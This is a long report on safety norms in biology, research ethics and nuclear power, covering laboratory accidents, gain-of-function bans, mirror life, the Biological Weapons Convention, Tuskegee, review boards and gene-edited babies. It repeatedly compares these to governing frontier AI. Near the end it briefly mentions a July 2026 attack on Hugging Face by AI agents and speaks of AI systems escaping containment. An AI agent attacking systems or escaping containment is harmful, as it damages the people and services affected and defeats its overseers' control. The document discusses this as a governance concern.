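Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Scientists can work on an open bench, and they wash their hands afterwards. Level 2 is for moderate hazards such as salmonella, and adds restricted access and ventilated cabinets for work that might splash or spray. Level 3 is for serious diseases that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis. Air flows into the laboratory and not out of it, and staff open samples only inside cabinets. Level 4 is for microbes such as Ebola. Staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into sealed cabinets.

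Laboratory safety depends heavily on equipment, but people have to use it properly. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early review of laboratory infections, published in 1941, that covered 50 cases of typhoid going back to 1885. Investigators knew the route of infection in 23 of them, and in 16 of those the victim had been sucking liquid into a glass tube by mouth. The norm against doing this is now about as close to a taboo as laboratory work has, but it also became easy to follow once every bench had a cheap mechanical substitute.

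These habits, together with a willingness to admit mistakes, are called "biosafety culture". Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* attributes some avoidable errors to senior people who ignore workers' concerns, don't let them do the work properly, or make them afraid to report incidents. A good culture therefore depends as much on the head of the laboratory as on the technicians.

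Even the best-resourced laboratories have trouble getting staff to report safety incidents. After accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, an outside panel examined the agency's safety practices. According to Relias Media, the panel found that a significant share of staff worried that reporting an exposure would have repercussions for themselves or the agency. Some staff in the laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens feared trouble with the regulator. Strict penalties can therefore discourage reporting, because a laboratory that fears losing its licence has a reason to stay quiet about a near miss.

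Scientists also tend to overrate their own safety. About 2,400 of them answered an international survey described in Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, and 86% thought their laboratories were safe places to work, although just under half had been injured at work. Lab News' *Are you safe in your lab?* reports that 26% of junior researchers in a survey had suffered an injury they didn't report to their supervisor. (These figures cover all injuries, such as animal bites and chemical fumes, so they don't measure how many infections go unreported. They do suggest that silence about accidents is ordinary.)

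### What the accident figures can and can't tell us

Blacksell and colleagues searched journals, databases and news reports for infections caught in laboratories between 2000 and 2021. They found 309 infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 cases in which a pathogen escaped containment. Procedural errors, such as poor training, the wrong protective equipment or sniffing a culture dish, caused 69% of the infections. Most infections came from moderately hazardous pathogens. Salmonella accounted for more than half, and one outbreak in teaching and clinical laboratories across 38 American states infected 109 people. Only three infections came from pathogens in the highest risk group.

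These numbers are certainly too low. The United States accounts for 238 of the infections and China for 11, and differences in safety can't plausibly explain a gap that large. A survey published in 1951 asked about 5,000 American laboratories directly and found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths. Laboratories are probably much safer now, but part of the difference comes from the method, since asking laboratories directly uncovers more accidents than counting the ones they publish. Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) points out that many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents at all. Earlier catalogues had the same problem. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* notes that the case studies behind them rely on self-reporting.

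The figures look very different where reporting is compulsory. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates the American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2024 it had 230 registered organisations, carried out 196 inspections and received 273 reports of releases, which include possible exposures of workers. None of these led to illness, death or spread. In 2018 there were 193 such reports and again no illnesses, according to an official report reproduced by the campaign group Judicial Watch. SEJ's *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps With Toxic Agents* gives a similar total for 2015, also with no illnesses.

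The rise from 193 to 273 reports could mean that laboratories became more careless or that their staff became more honest, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. But it does show that a well-run system catches hundreds of small failures a year before they hurt anyone. This is the best evidence in biology for a norm of care backed by an institution. The programme can inspect buildings, check inventories and refuse people access (it turned away 18 in 2024), and doctors can test an exposed worker for infection.

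Accidents still happen occasionally, even at the highest containment levels. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus infected workers in high-containment laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six such escapes, one of them from a level 4 laboratory. In Beijing the infection spread outside the laboratory and killed a researcher's mother before health officials contained it. Experience doesn't guarantee safety either. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) examined nine incidents that led to infections, and most of the people infected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years.

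This failure rate is tolerable in biosafety because most accidents are small and the profession can learn from each one. Developers could not learn this way from an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe the first time its containment failed.

### Repeated pauses on risky pathogen research

Biologists agree that precautions are enough for most laboratory work, but they have never agreed about experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily. Supporters say such research helps them design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve. Opponents say no vaccine is worth the risk of an accident that starts a pandemic.

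| Period | What stopped | Who had to comply | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Some experiments on bird flu | Leading flu researchers, voluntarily | Work resumed after about a year |
| 2014–2017 | Some work on flu, SARS and MERS | Researchers with US federal funding | Case-by-case review replaced the pause |
| From 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Researchers with US federal funding | A funding ban in 2026, with the suspension still in force until agencies set up the new reviews |

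The 2014 pause came a few months after the accidents at the CDC and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the NIH campus, so this norm, like many safety norms, tightened after a scare. The latest round of changes began in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens harmful new properties. The resulting rules, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026 and replace four earlier policies, from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

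Most of those policies relied on extra review. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition. The policy lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, and bars federal money for research that seeks or risks any of them and could seriously harm society. Scientists must assess their own proposals and certify the result in writing. An independent board reviews borderline projects and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists say raise no concern. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones.

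Private funding is the obvious gap in the ban. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. For now, institutions that receive federal life-science funding must report risky work paid for by others, while those without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. The ban also mostly excludes purely computational research, including software for designing new biological agents.

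Many scientists dislike the policy. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in facilities and training than risk banning research that prevents or treats illness. He is arguing for a care norm over an abstention norm. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some people who want tighter rules think the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow. A Chinese article, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict. It adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

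Five policies in fourteen years suggest that there is no settled norm. Biologists agree that nobody should create a pandemic, but they disagree about which experiments that rules out, and each government decides again. A funder can impose abstention on people who don't believe in it, but the rule then lasts only as long as the funder supports it. Dangerous AI research is similarly hard to define, because the same training run can produce a better research assistant and a more dangerous agent. A government funder would also have much less power over AI, since private companies pay for most frontier work.

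### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. No one has made one, but several researchers used to see it as an interesting long-term goal. Like most scientists who had considered the question, they assumed that a mirror organism would barely interact with ordinary life and so would be harmless.

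On 12 December 2024 a group of scientists warned that mirror bacteria, built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, might evade the defences of people, animals and plants and multiply unchecked. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The warning had 38 authors, according to Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024), and was based on a 299-page technical report described by AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association. Many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life signed the warning, according to *biological risk from the mirror world*.

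Their recommendation is a textbook abstention norm. It says that mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures, should not be created", as quoted by the news site Common Dreams. They also asked funders not to pay for such work. The exit condition for the ban is compelling evidence that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so anyone who wants to lift the ban would have to do the safety research first.

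The norm spread quickly. In February 2025, two months after the warning, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after another meeting at Asilomar. Members of the original group wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped and no scientist still had the long-term goal of creating them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) then recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

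In July 2026 the United States took the first major step by a government when its new policy included the creation of mirror organisms in its funding ban. That was 19 months after the warning, which is very fast for an official rule. But the rule is a footnote to the policy on pathogens and, like the rest of that policy, doesn't cover privately funded work. By September 2026 no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to 虎嗅网.

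So an abstention norm can form within months, years before anyone can build the thing it forbids. This norm was easier to form because few people had to change their plans. Mirror life was a small field with little funding, and making a mirror organism has no practical benefit, according to *Risky Business* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The scientists who gave up the goal kept their jobs and could continue with related work. Frontier AI developers would lose far more by abandoning their work, including existing products and customers.

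Nobody has had a chance to break the norm, either. Axios put the ability to make mirror life at least a decade away. *Biological risk from the mirror world* put it decades away, but its estimate explicitly left out the possibility that AI might speed up biology, which is a major omission in 2026. In March 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board found that the ability to create mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. Laboratories had already built mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and further progress could enable more people to attempt a whole organism.

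Scientists disagree about how early on this path the ban should apply. Mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs, partly because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China whose laboratory makes such molecules, says that a mirror organism is "far beyond the reach of present-day science". *MIT Technology Review*'s article *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Zhu and others consider a broad moratorium on early-stage research premature. Forbidding the final step requires scientists to give up almost nothing today, but if each earlier step is useful and allowed, the final step will eventually be easy. The norm won't really be tested until someone with a reason to take that step has most of the parts available.

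### The ban on biological weapons

The organisers of Asilomar could leave biological weapons out of the discussion partly because governments seemed to have dealt with them. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, a month after the conference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had forbidden only the use of these weapons in war. The new convention also forbade countries to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire them, which made it the kind of abstention norm that many people want for AI.

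The convention had no inspectors. Members could consult one another about suspicions or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto. Checking would have been hard in any case, since the convention allows members to keep microbes in any amount that has a peaceful justification, and a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Western governments accepted this weakness partly because they thought biological weapons had little military value, especially for countries with nuclear weapons.

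The Soviet Union did want biological weapons. It was one of three governments, with the United States and Britain, that kept the treaty's official documents. In the years around signing, it expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and aimed, among other things, to apply the new genetic techniques to weapons. Soviet biologists had also attended Asilomar, where the agenda covered accidents with those techniques but not their use by armies.

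In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but it couldn't prove this, and some capable outsiders found the Soviet story plausible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present the meat explanation to American scientists.

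The truth came out through a defector, a new government and a scientific investigation. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. This was thirteen years after the deaths and about twenty after the treaty opened for signature. Meselson led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most of them had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound, which fitted a cloud of spores rather than bad meat.

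According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, the leak happened because one shift removed a clogged air filter and didn't record this in the official log, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek heard the story second-hand, but if it's true, an ordinary biosafety lapse exposed one of the largest treaty violations in history.

The norm had some effect on Soviet leaders. They hid the programme and lied about it for years, which would have been pointless if other countries hadn't cared. But they could hide their laboratories, unlike a nuclear strike, so concern for reputation led them to conceal the work rather than stop it.

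Professional culture didn't fill the gap. Thousands of scientists and doctors took part in work that their country had sworn not to do, and about fifteen years passed before a senior one told the outside world. Many knew only their own part because the work was divided up to keep it secret, and talking was dangerous. Alibek recalled believing that the Americans were secretly doing the same. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, so even a Soviet official who disliked the weapons had an excuse to continue.

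The United States stopped its biological weapons programme, but the Soviet Union expanded its own. Only the more careful government abstained, and for two decades the remaining programme belonged to the one more willing to deceive. The world escaped fairly lightly because no one used the stockpile in a war. If a norm against building dangerous AI failed in the same way, the world might be less lucky, since a system that has already been built could do damage without a war.

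In the 1990s the convention's members tried to add inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch determined cheats and would expose the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies. AI companies could also object that inspections would expose secrets about their models, although inspectors would find a large cluster of chips more easily than a biological weapons plant in an ordinary-looking factory.

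## Research ethics, from the Nuremberg Code to gene-edited babies

Unlike Soviet weapons scientists, who had to hide their work, doctors who mistreated research subjects in the decades after 1945 often published the results. The norms on experimenting on people are mostly care norms, which let researchers proceed if they get consent, keep the risks reasonable and show their plans to a committee first. These norms cover nearly everyone who tests a drug on patients, so far more people have to comply with them than with the norms on nuclear or biological weapons. The first American law came 27 years after the first international code.

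### From a code to a law

In August 1947 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted 16 people, most of them doctors, of crimes that included lethal experiments on concentration-camp prisoners. The judges also listed ten conditions for acceptable experiments, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is absolutely essential. The German government had already required consent in guidelines it issued in 1931.

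| Year | Rule | What it added | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Nuremberg Code | Consent as an absolute requirement | Nobody, once the trial was over |
| 1964 | Declaration of Helsinki | An international code from doctors' own associations | Other doctors, by disapproval |
| 1966 | US Public Health Service policy | Committee review before a grant | The funder |
| 1974 | National Research Act | Review boards as a legal requirement | The federal health department |
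| 1979 | Belmont Report | Three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice | Nobody directly |
| 1991 | Common Rule | One set of rules for 15 federal departments and agencies | Each of those agencies |

American doctors readily agreed with the Nuremberg Code because they thought it was meant for Nazis, not for them. Jay Katz, a physician and legal scholar, later said they saw it as a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary one for ordinary doctors. The code also suited experiments on healthy prisoners better than trials on sick patients, where research and treatment overlap. The Declaration of Helsinki dealt with this overlap partly by loosening the consent requirement. When research was combined with treatment, doctors were to get consent "if at all possible, consistent with patient psychology". Under either code, a researcher who ignored consent risked very little and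 might gain a publication.

In *Ethics and Clinical Research* (1966), Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, showed how little had changed. He described 22 studies in which researchers had put people at risk, mostly without telling them. In one, doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and some of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to children in an institution for the mentally disabled. Beecher had started with 50 examples, of which only two mentioned consent. He still thought the best protection for patients was a conscientious investigator, which meant relying on the professional culture that had produced the studies.

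The Tuskegee study shows how badly that culture could fail. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to observe about 400 Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama. Its doctors told the men they had "bad blood", and kept them from getting penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. Estimates of how many died of syphilis range from 28 to about 100. The doctors published around a dozen papers on the study, so other specialists could read about it for decades. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, complained in 1966 and 1968. In 1969 a panel made up mostly of doctors recommended continuing the study.

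Buxtun eventually gave the story to a journalist, and the Associated Press published it in July 1972. The study ended within months, and Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974.

Review boards existed before Congress required them. In 1963, doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. The scandal alarmed officials at the National Institutes of Health, and in 1966 the Public Health Service made committee review a condition of its grants. That rule covered outside institutions but not the Tuskegee study, which the service ran itself. After Tuskegee became a worse scandal, Congress made the rule law.

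Abuses become a scandal only if someone has the power and the will to expose them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021) point out in *Making sense of it all* that the experiments Japan's Unit 731 carried out on Chinese people during the Second World War didn't lead to research-ethics institutions in China, the way the Nazi experiments and Tuskegee did in the West. American officials had given the unit's leaders immunity in exchange for their data, so there was no equivalent of the Nuremberg trial.

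### How a review board works

An institutional review board is a committee, often at a university, that must approve a study on people before it starts. Under the Common Rule it has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution.

Suppose a researcher with a federal grant wants to test a new migraine drug. She sends the board her plan, her consent form and her advertisements for volunteers. An anonymous survey would probably be exempt from review, and a single experienced member might be able to approve a study with only minimal risk, but a drug trial usually goes to the whole board. According to *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice*, the members check whether the balance of benefits and risks is favourable, whether she is choosing her subjects fairly, and whether her consent process is adequate. They can approve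 the study, ask for changes or reject it, and they can stop it later if volunteers are getting hurt.

Ethics boards get their power from research funders. In 2001 a healthy 24-year-old volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, and federal officials suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. The suspension gave hundreds of researchers outside the study a reason to care about their colleagues' ethics.

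Research that funders and regulators don't control often escapes ethics review. *Exploring Ethics* gives the example of Facebook, whose researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users in 2012 to see whether emotions spread from person to person. They relied on the site's general terms of service for consent. Journals typically ask for a review board's approval, and some AI conferences ask for ethics statements, but a company that doesn't want to publish can ignore both. American regulators, however, require board review for trials of new drugs, even when drug companies fund the trials themselves. Controlling which products can be sold may therefore be a better way to govern a private industry than controlling grants.

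### Whether the boards prevent harm

Nobody knows how much harm review boards prevent. CenterWatch's *NIH official sees need to evaluate effectiveness of IRBs* reports that the bioethicist Christine Grady and a colleague found 45 studies of the boards from the previous two or three decades, none of which tried to measure how well the boards protect people. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers, of which about three-quarters assessed administrative processes and only seven studied research participants.

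This is partly because, as the University of Pennsylvania explains, it is much easier to document a harm that happened than one that a board prevented. No board would approve the obvious experiment, which is to let some risky studies skip review and count the injuries. The historical record is mildly encouraging, since nobody has exposed an American study begun after 1974 that compares with Tuskegee. But lawsuits, journalists and changing attitudes to race and to doctors' authority could explain much of that.

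*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues, who observed 104 reviews by 20 review board panels at large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. In half of the reviews they didn't compare the risks with the benefits, and in 21% of reviews of the riskier studies they didn't discuss ways to reduce the risk. Members may have thought about these things before the meeting and seen no problem. Still, the pattern suggests boards spend a lot of their effort on the consent form, the document that would matter most in a lawsuit.

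Boards also treat the same study differently. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one hospital-improvement project through 14 boards. Twelve gave it the quick form of review and two sent it to a full meeting. Eleven of the 14 sites had to get documented consent. The boards can't all have applied the rules correctly, although none of the differences shows that a participant was in danger.

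The harshest critics think the review boards cause deaths. Joshua Pearce, an engineering researcher at Western University in Canada, argues in *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* that dying patients should have much more authority over the risks they take, because a slow review can be deadlier for them than an unproven drug. His *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* (2026) cites a large multi-site study in which the median time from the first planning call to approval by a central board was 216 days. It also cites a project that cut the boards' turnaround from 63 days to about 19, which suggests that much of the delay is avoidable.

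Min-Fu Tsan, who defends the present system, replied that Pearce had no data showing that boards delay trials. Tsan also argued that a 2018 revision of the Common Rule had solved the worst problem by having a single board review most federally funded multi-site studies. In response, Pearce cites later research in which single-board review often shifted the burden elsewhere or increased it. Robert Steel, a more sympathetic commentator, agrees with Pearce that a delay is unacceptable if it causes more deaths than it prevents. But Steel worries that giving patients experimental drugs outside trials would slow the collection of reliable data, which would harm later patients.

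Pearce is right that review takes time, but the longest delays he cites probably include much besides ethics review. In Patel and colleagues' study, boards took an average of 14 days to approve the project, while local researchers took 45 days to submit it. Silberman and Kahn's review of the evidence, *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2011), found only one kind of research, studies at several sites, that local reviews were likely to burden. Pearce also can't show that boards kill more people than they save without knowing how many they save.

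Defenders of review boards lack evidence too. In Relias Media's interview *Researcher: Measure the Quality and Efficacy of IRBs*, Tsan said it's reasonable to expect good boards to protect people better, but conceded that nobody yet knows how to measure the quality of their reviews. Such measurements would also miss one plausible benefit, which is that researchers are less likely to propose a study like Tuskegee when they know a committee will read their plans.

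Inspectors rarely check the boards themselves. The health department oversees about 2,300 of them, and one of its agencies aims for three or four routine inspections a year, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. At that rate the agency would need more than 500 years to visit each board. The American programme for the most dangerous pathogens, by contrast, carries out almost one inspection a year for every organisation it oversees. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2023) also drew attention to private equity firms buying up boards, which raises concerns about conflicts of interest. A commercial board is paid by the people whose studies it judges, and commercial auditors of AI companies would have the same conflict of interest.

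### The norm against gene-edited babies

Most research ethics is about how to do a study, but biologists also developed a norm of abstaining from one use of their work, editing embryos that will become children. In 2012 scientists invented CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Doctors can use it on an adult's blood cells, and any mistake stays with that patient. If they edit an embryo and a child is born, the change can end up in every cell of the child's body, including sperm or eggs, and pass to later generations.

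In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing" (editing that descendants can inherit) until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society that the proposed use was appropriate. Laboratories can work towards resolving the safety questions, but nobody explained how to tell when society had reached broad agreement.

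He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, broke the norm within three years. Chen and colleagues cite the official Chinese investigation, which found that he secretly assembled a team in 2016 and recruited eight couples from March 2017, using forged ethics papers. The man in each couple had HIV. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had other people take the men's blood tests. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* adds that the hospital named on the ethics approval denied reviewing the study and said the signatures were forged.

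The experiment was also bad medicine. He Jiankui wanted to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, but fertility doctors could already prevent a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, as He's own team did. Neither of the twin girls got the exact change he had intended, and he caused unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. On 25 November 2018 he announced their birth on YouTube. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019.

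He had told a number of scientists, many of them abroad, that he was editing embryos and implanting them. Some objected privately and some reacted well, but none of them told the public. In effect, the norm against informing on colleagues was stronger than the norm against editing babies. Chen and colleagues give three reasons for the silence: scientists expect colleagues to keep unpublished work confidential, a person who reports a colleague may lose collaborators, and there was no obvious international body to tell. They think that speaking up could have prevented at least one of the births, and that those who stayed quiet share a little of the blame.

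Braun and Meacham's *The trust game* (2019) describes near-universal condemnation after the news broke, including an open statement by 122 Chinese scientists. The *People's Daily* website first celebrated a historic breakthrough, then quickly deleted the article. On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. The charge was practising medicine illegally, because China's rule against implanting edited embryos had no legal force at the time. An amendment that took effect in 2021 made implanting them a crime.

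In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing. They included Feng Zhang, one of CRISPR's pioneers, and Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA pause in 1974. They proposed that countries voluntarily ban clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years, after which each country would decide whether to allow it. No binding international agreement followed. Later that year the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to implant edited embryos, and Russia's health ministry replied that doing so would be premature.

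### Companies that want to edit embryos

Start-ups now challenge the norm more than lone scientists do. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced a company called Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics. NPR (2025) described it as the first to publicly announce plans to create gene-edited babies. Tie promised to do it "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". Two other companies, Bootstrap Bio and Preventive, had similar ambitions. Preventive's investors include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency company Coinbase.

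The companies have not got very far. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio have both shut down, partly because of money problems and internal conflict, according to an article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group critical of heritable editing. Tie then founded Origin Genomics, which by September 2026 was testing ways to repair faulty genes, as Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

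The technology has improved faster than the companies. Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, describes two experiments by Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University. In 2020 the team used CRISPR to cut a faulty gene in embryos, and the repair failed in about half of them, sometimes destroying a whole chromosome. In 2026 it used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands, and found no such extensive damage. But some embryos became mosaics, in which only some cells carry the change. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so it can't be sure what the rest contain.

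People close to the field disagree widely about how soon anyone could do this responsibly. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports that Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that clinical use was three to five years away. Three professional societies for gene and cell therapy thought understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Max Berry, co-founder of another biotech company, told a conference that with enough money "you could probably get this done" abroad in one or two years.

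The medical need for gene editing is small, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can make several embryos through IVF and choose a healthy one. Undark cites an estimate that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve parents who would almost certainly pass one of 19 such diseases to every embryo. Berry concluded that the technology's real purpose is enhancement, such as taller or cleverer children, though experts doubt that editing could do much for traits that depend on hundreds of genes. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an organiser of the same conference, sees the danger of AI as a reason to loosen the norm on gene editing. He thinks advanced AI is likely to destroy the world and hopes that a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of surviving it.

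The law varies by country. In the United States, a rider of roughly 100 words stops the drug regulator from considering trials with edited embryos, but Congress has to renew it in the spending bills each year. Tie sees a way round federal restrictions in state "Right to Try" laws, which legislators originally wrote to give dying patients access to unapproved drugs, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. A reporter told KQED that Preventive has explored working in other places, possibly the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. In July 2026 Japan's parliament banned the implantation of edited embryos, with penalties of up to ten years in prison, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research remains legal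 there, but scientists must submit their plans to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

So far the norm is holding in the sense that matters most, because the three children from He's experiment are still the only publicly known people born from edited embryos. But conviction is only part of the reason. The method isn't ready, few patients need it, and several countries would imprison a doctor for using it. Conviction also seems to be weakening. In 2026 the Center for Genetics and Society republished an article about scientists who privately favour a more liberal approach but are mostly too timid to say so. If they start speaking openly just as the technical problems shrink, the first condition from 2015 may become the only one, and the norm would then allow edited babies as long as they were made carefully.

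### When the first breach can't be undone

He's experiment was a serious wrong to the families involved, but the norm survived it. China made the act a crime, and He's imprisonment probably deters some of the scientists who now keep quiet about their views. Even the danger to later generations starts small. Experts warn that an edit would be hard to remove once it had spread through the population, but three children won't spread it far for decades, and doctors could test their future embryos. (He told the *New York Times* in January 2026 that all three are healthy. Zimmer notes that nobody independent has ever checked.)

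Research ethics as a whole developed through failures in which researchers harmed a limited number of people, somebody exposed the harm, and the survivors and the public demanded better rules. As with laboratory accidents, this works only if society survives each failure. The Nazi experiments, the Brooklyn injections and Tuskegee all came before the American law of 1974. If each had carried a 40% chance of catastrophe, the invented figure used earlier for misaligned AI, the chance of avoiding catastrophe all three times would have been about 22%.

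The threat of punishment also becomes less useful as the possible harm grows. A court can imprison a scientist after an experiment on three children, but there may be nobody able to punish a developer whose AI system causes a global catastrophe. Developers who sincerely believe their system is safe won't expect to be punished, just as He Jiankui apparently expected applause. Small failures could still prompt developers and governments to tighten their rules, as scandals did in medicine. One example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, which did limited damage. But this depends on dangerous systems failing in small, visible ways before they fail in large ones.

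Approval in advance is therefore the most useful part of research ethics when a harm can't be undone. A review board can reject a plan before anyone is hurt, but it mostly reads what researchers choose to send it. He Jiankui got past this safeguard with forged signatures, which the hospital disowned only after the twins had been born. An equivalent for AI would therefore need its own way of finding out what a developer was training.

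## Safety culture in nuclear power, aviation and surgery

Review boards judge a plan before the work starts, but safety in nuclear plants, airliners and operating theatres depends on what ordinary staff do every day when nobody is checking. People in these industries call the habits that keep this work safe "safety culture". It is a care norm, and biosafety culture is one branch of it.

### Where the term came from

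In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test for which the operators had disabled several safety systems. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used the term "safety culture" in its report on the accident, and the term became popular before anyone had defined it precisely. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the characteristics and attitudes in organisations and individuals that give safety issues, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

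The group expected managers to reply "But this is what we do already", so it also described what a good plant looks like. In such a plant, workers report their own mistakes, including those that did no harm, and managers treat the reports as useful information. Managers still discipline people for gross negligence, but not in a way that leads others to hide errors. Anyone who meets something unexpected stops and thinks, even if this delays the work, and rewards don't depend on output alone.

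In 1992 the same group revised its account of Chernobyl and put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. When the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, the control rods briefly increased the power in part of the core before they could reduce it. Engineers had seen this effect at a similar plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the Chernobyl operators didn't know about it. More caution might have kept them out of trouble, but even a very cautious crew would have trusted the shutdown button.

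### American nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies and wrote one of the fullest descriptions of it.

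By then INPO was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and a third were staff from other companies' plants who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks on site, watching people work and testing operators on a simulator. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

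Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s.

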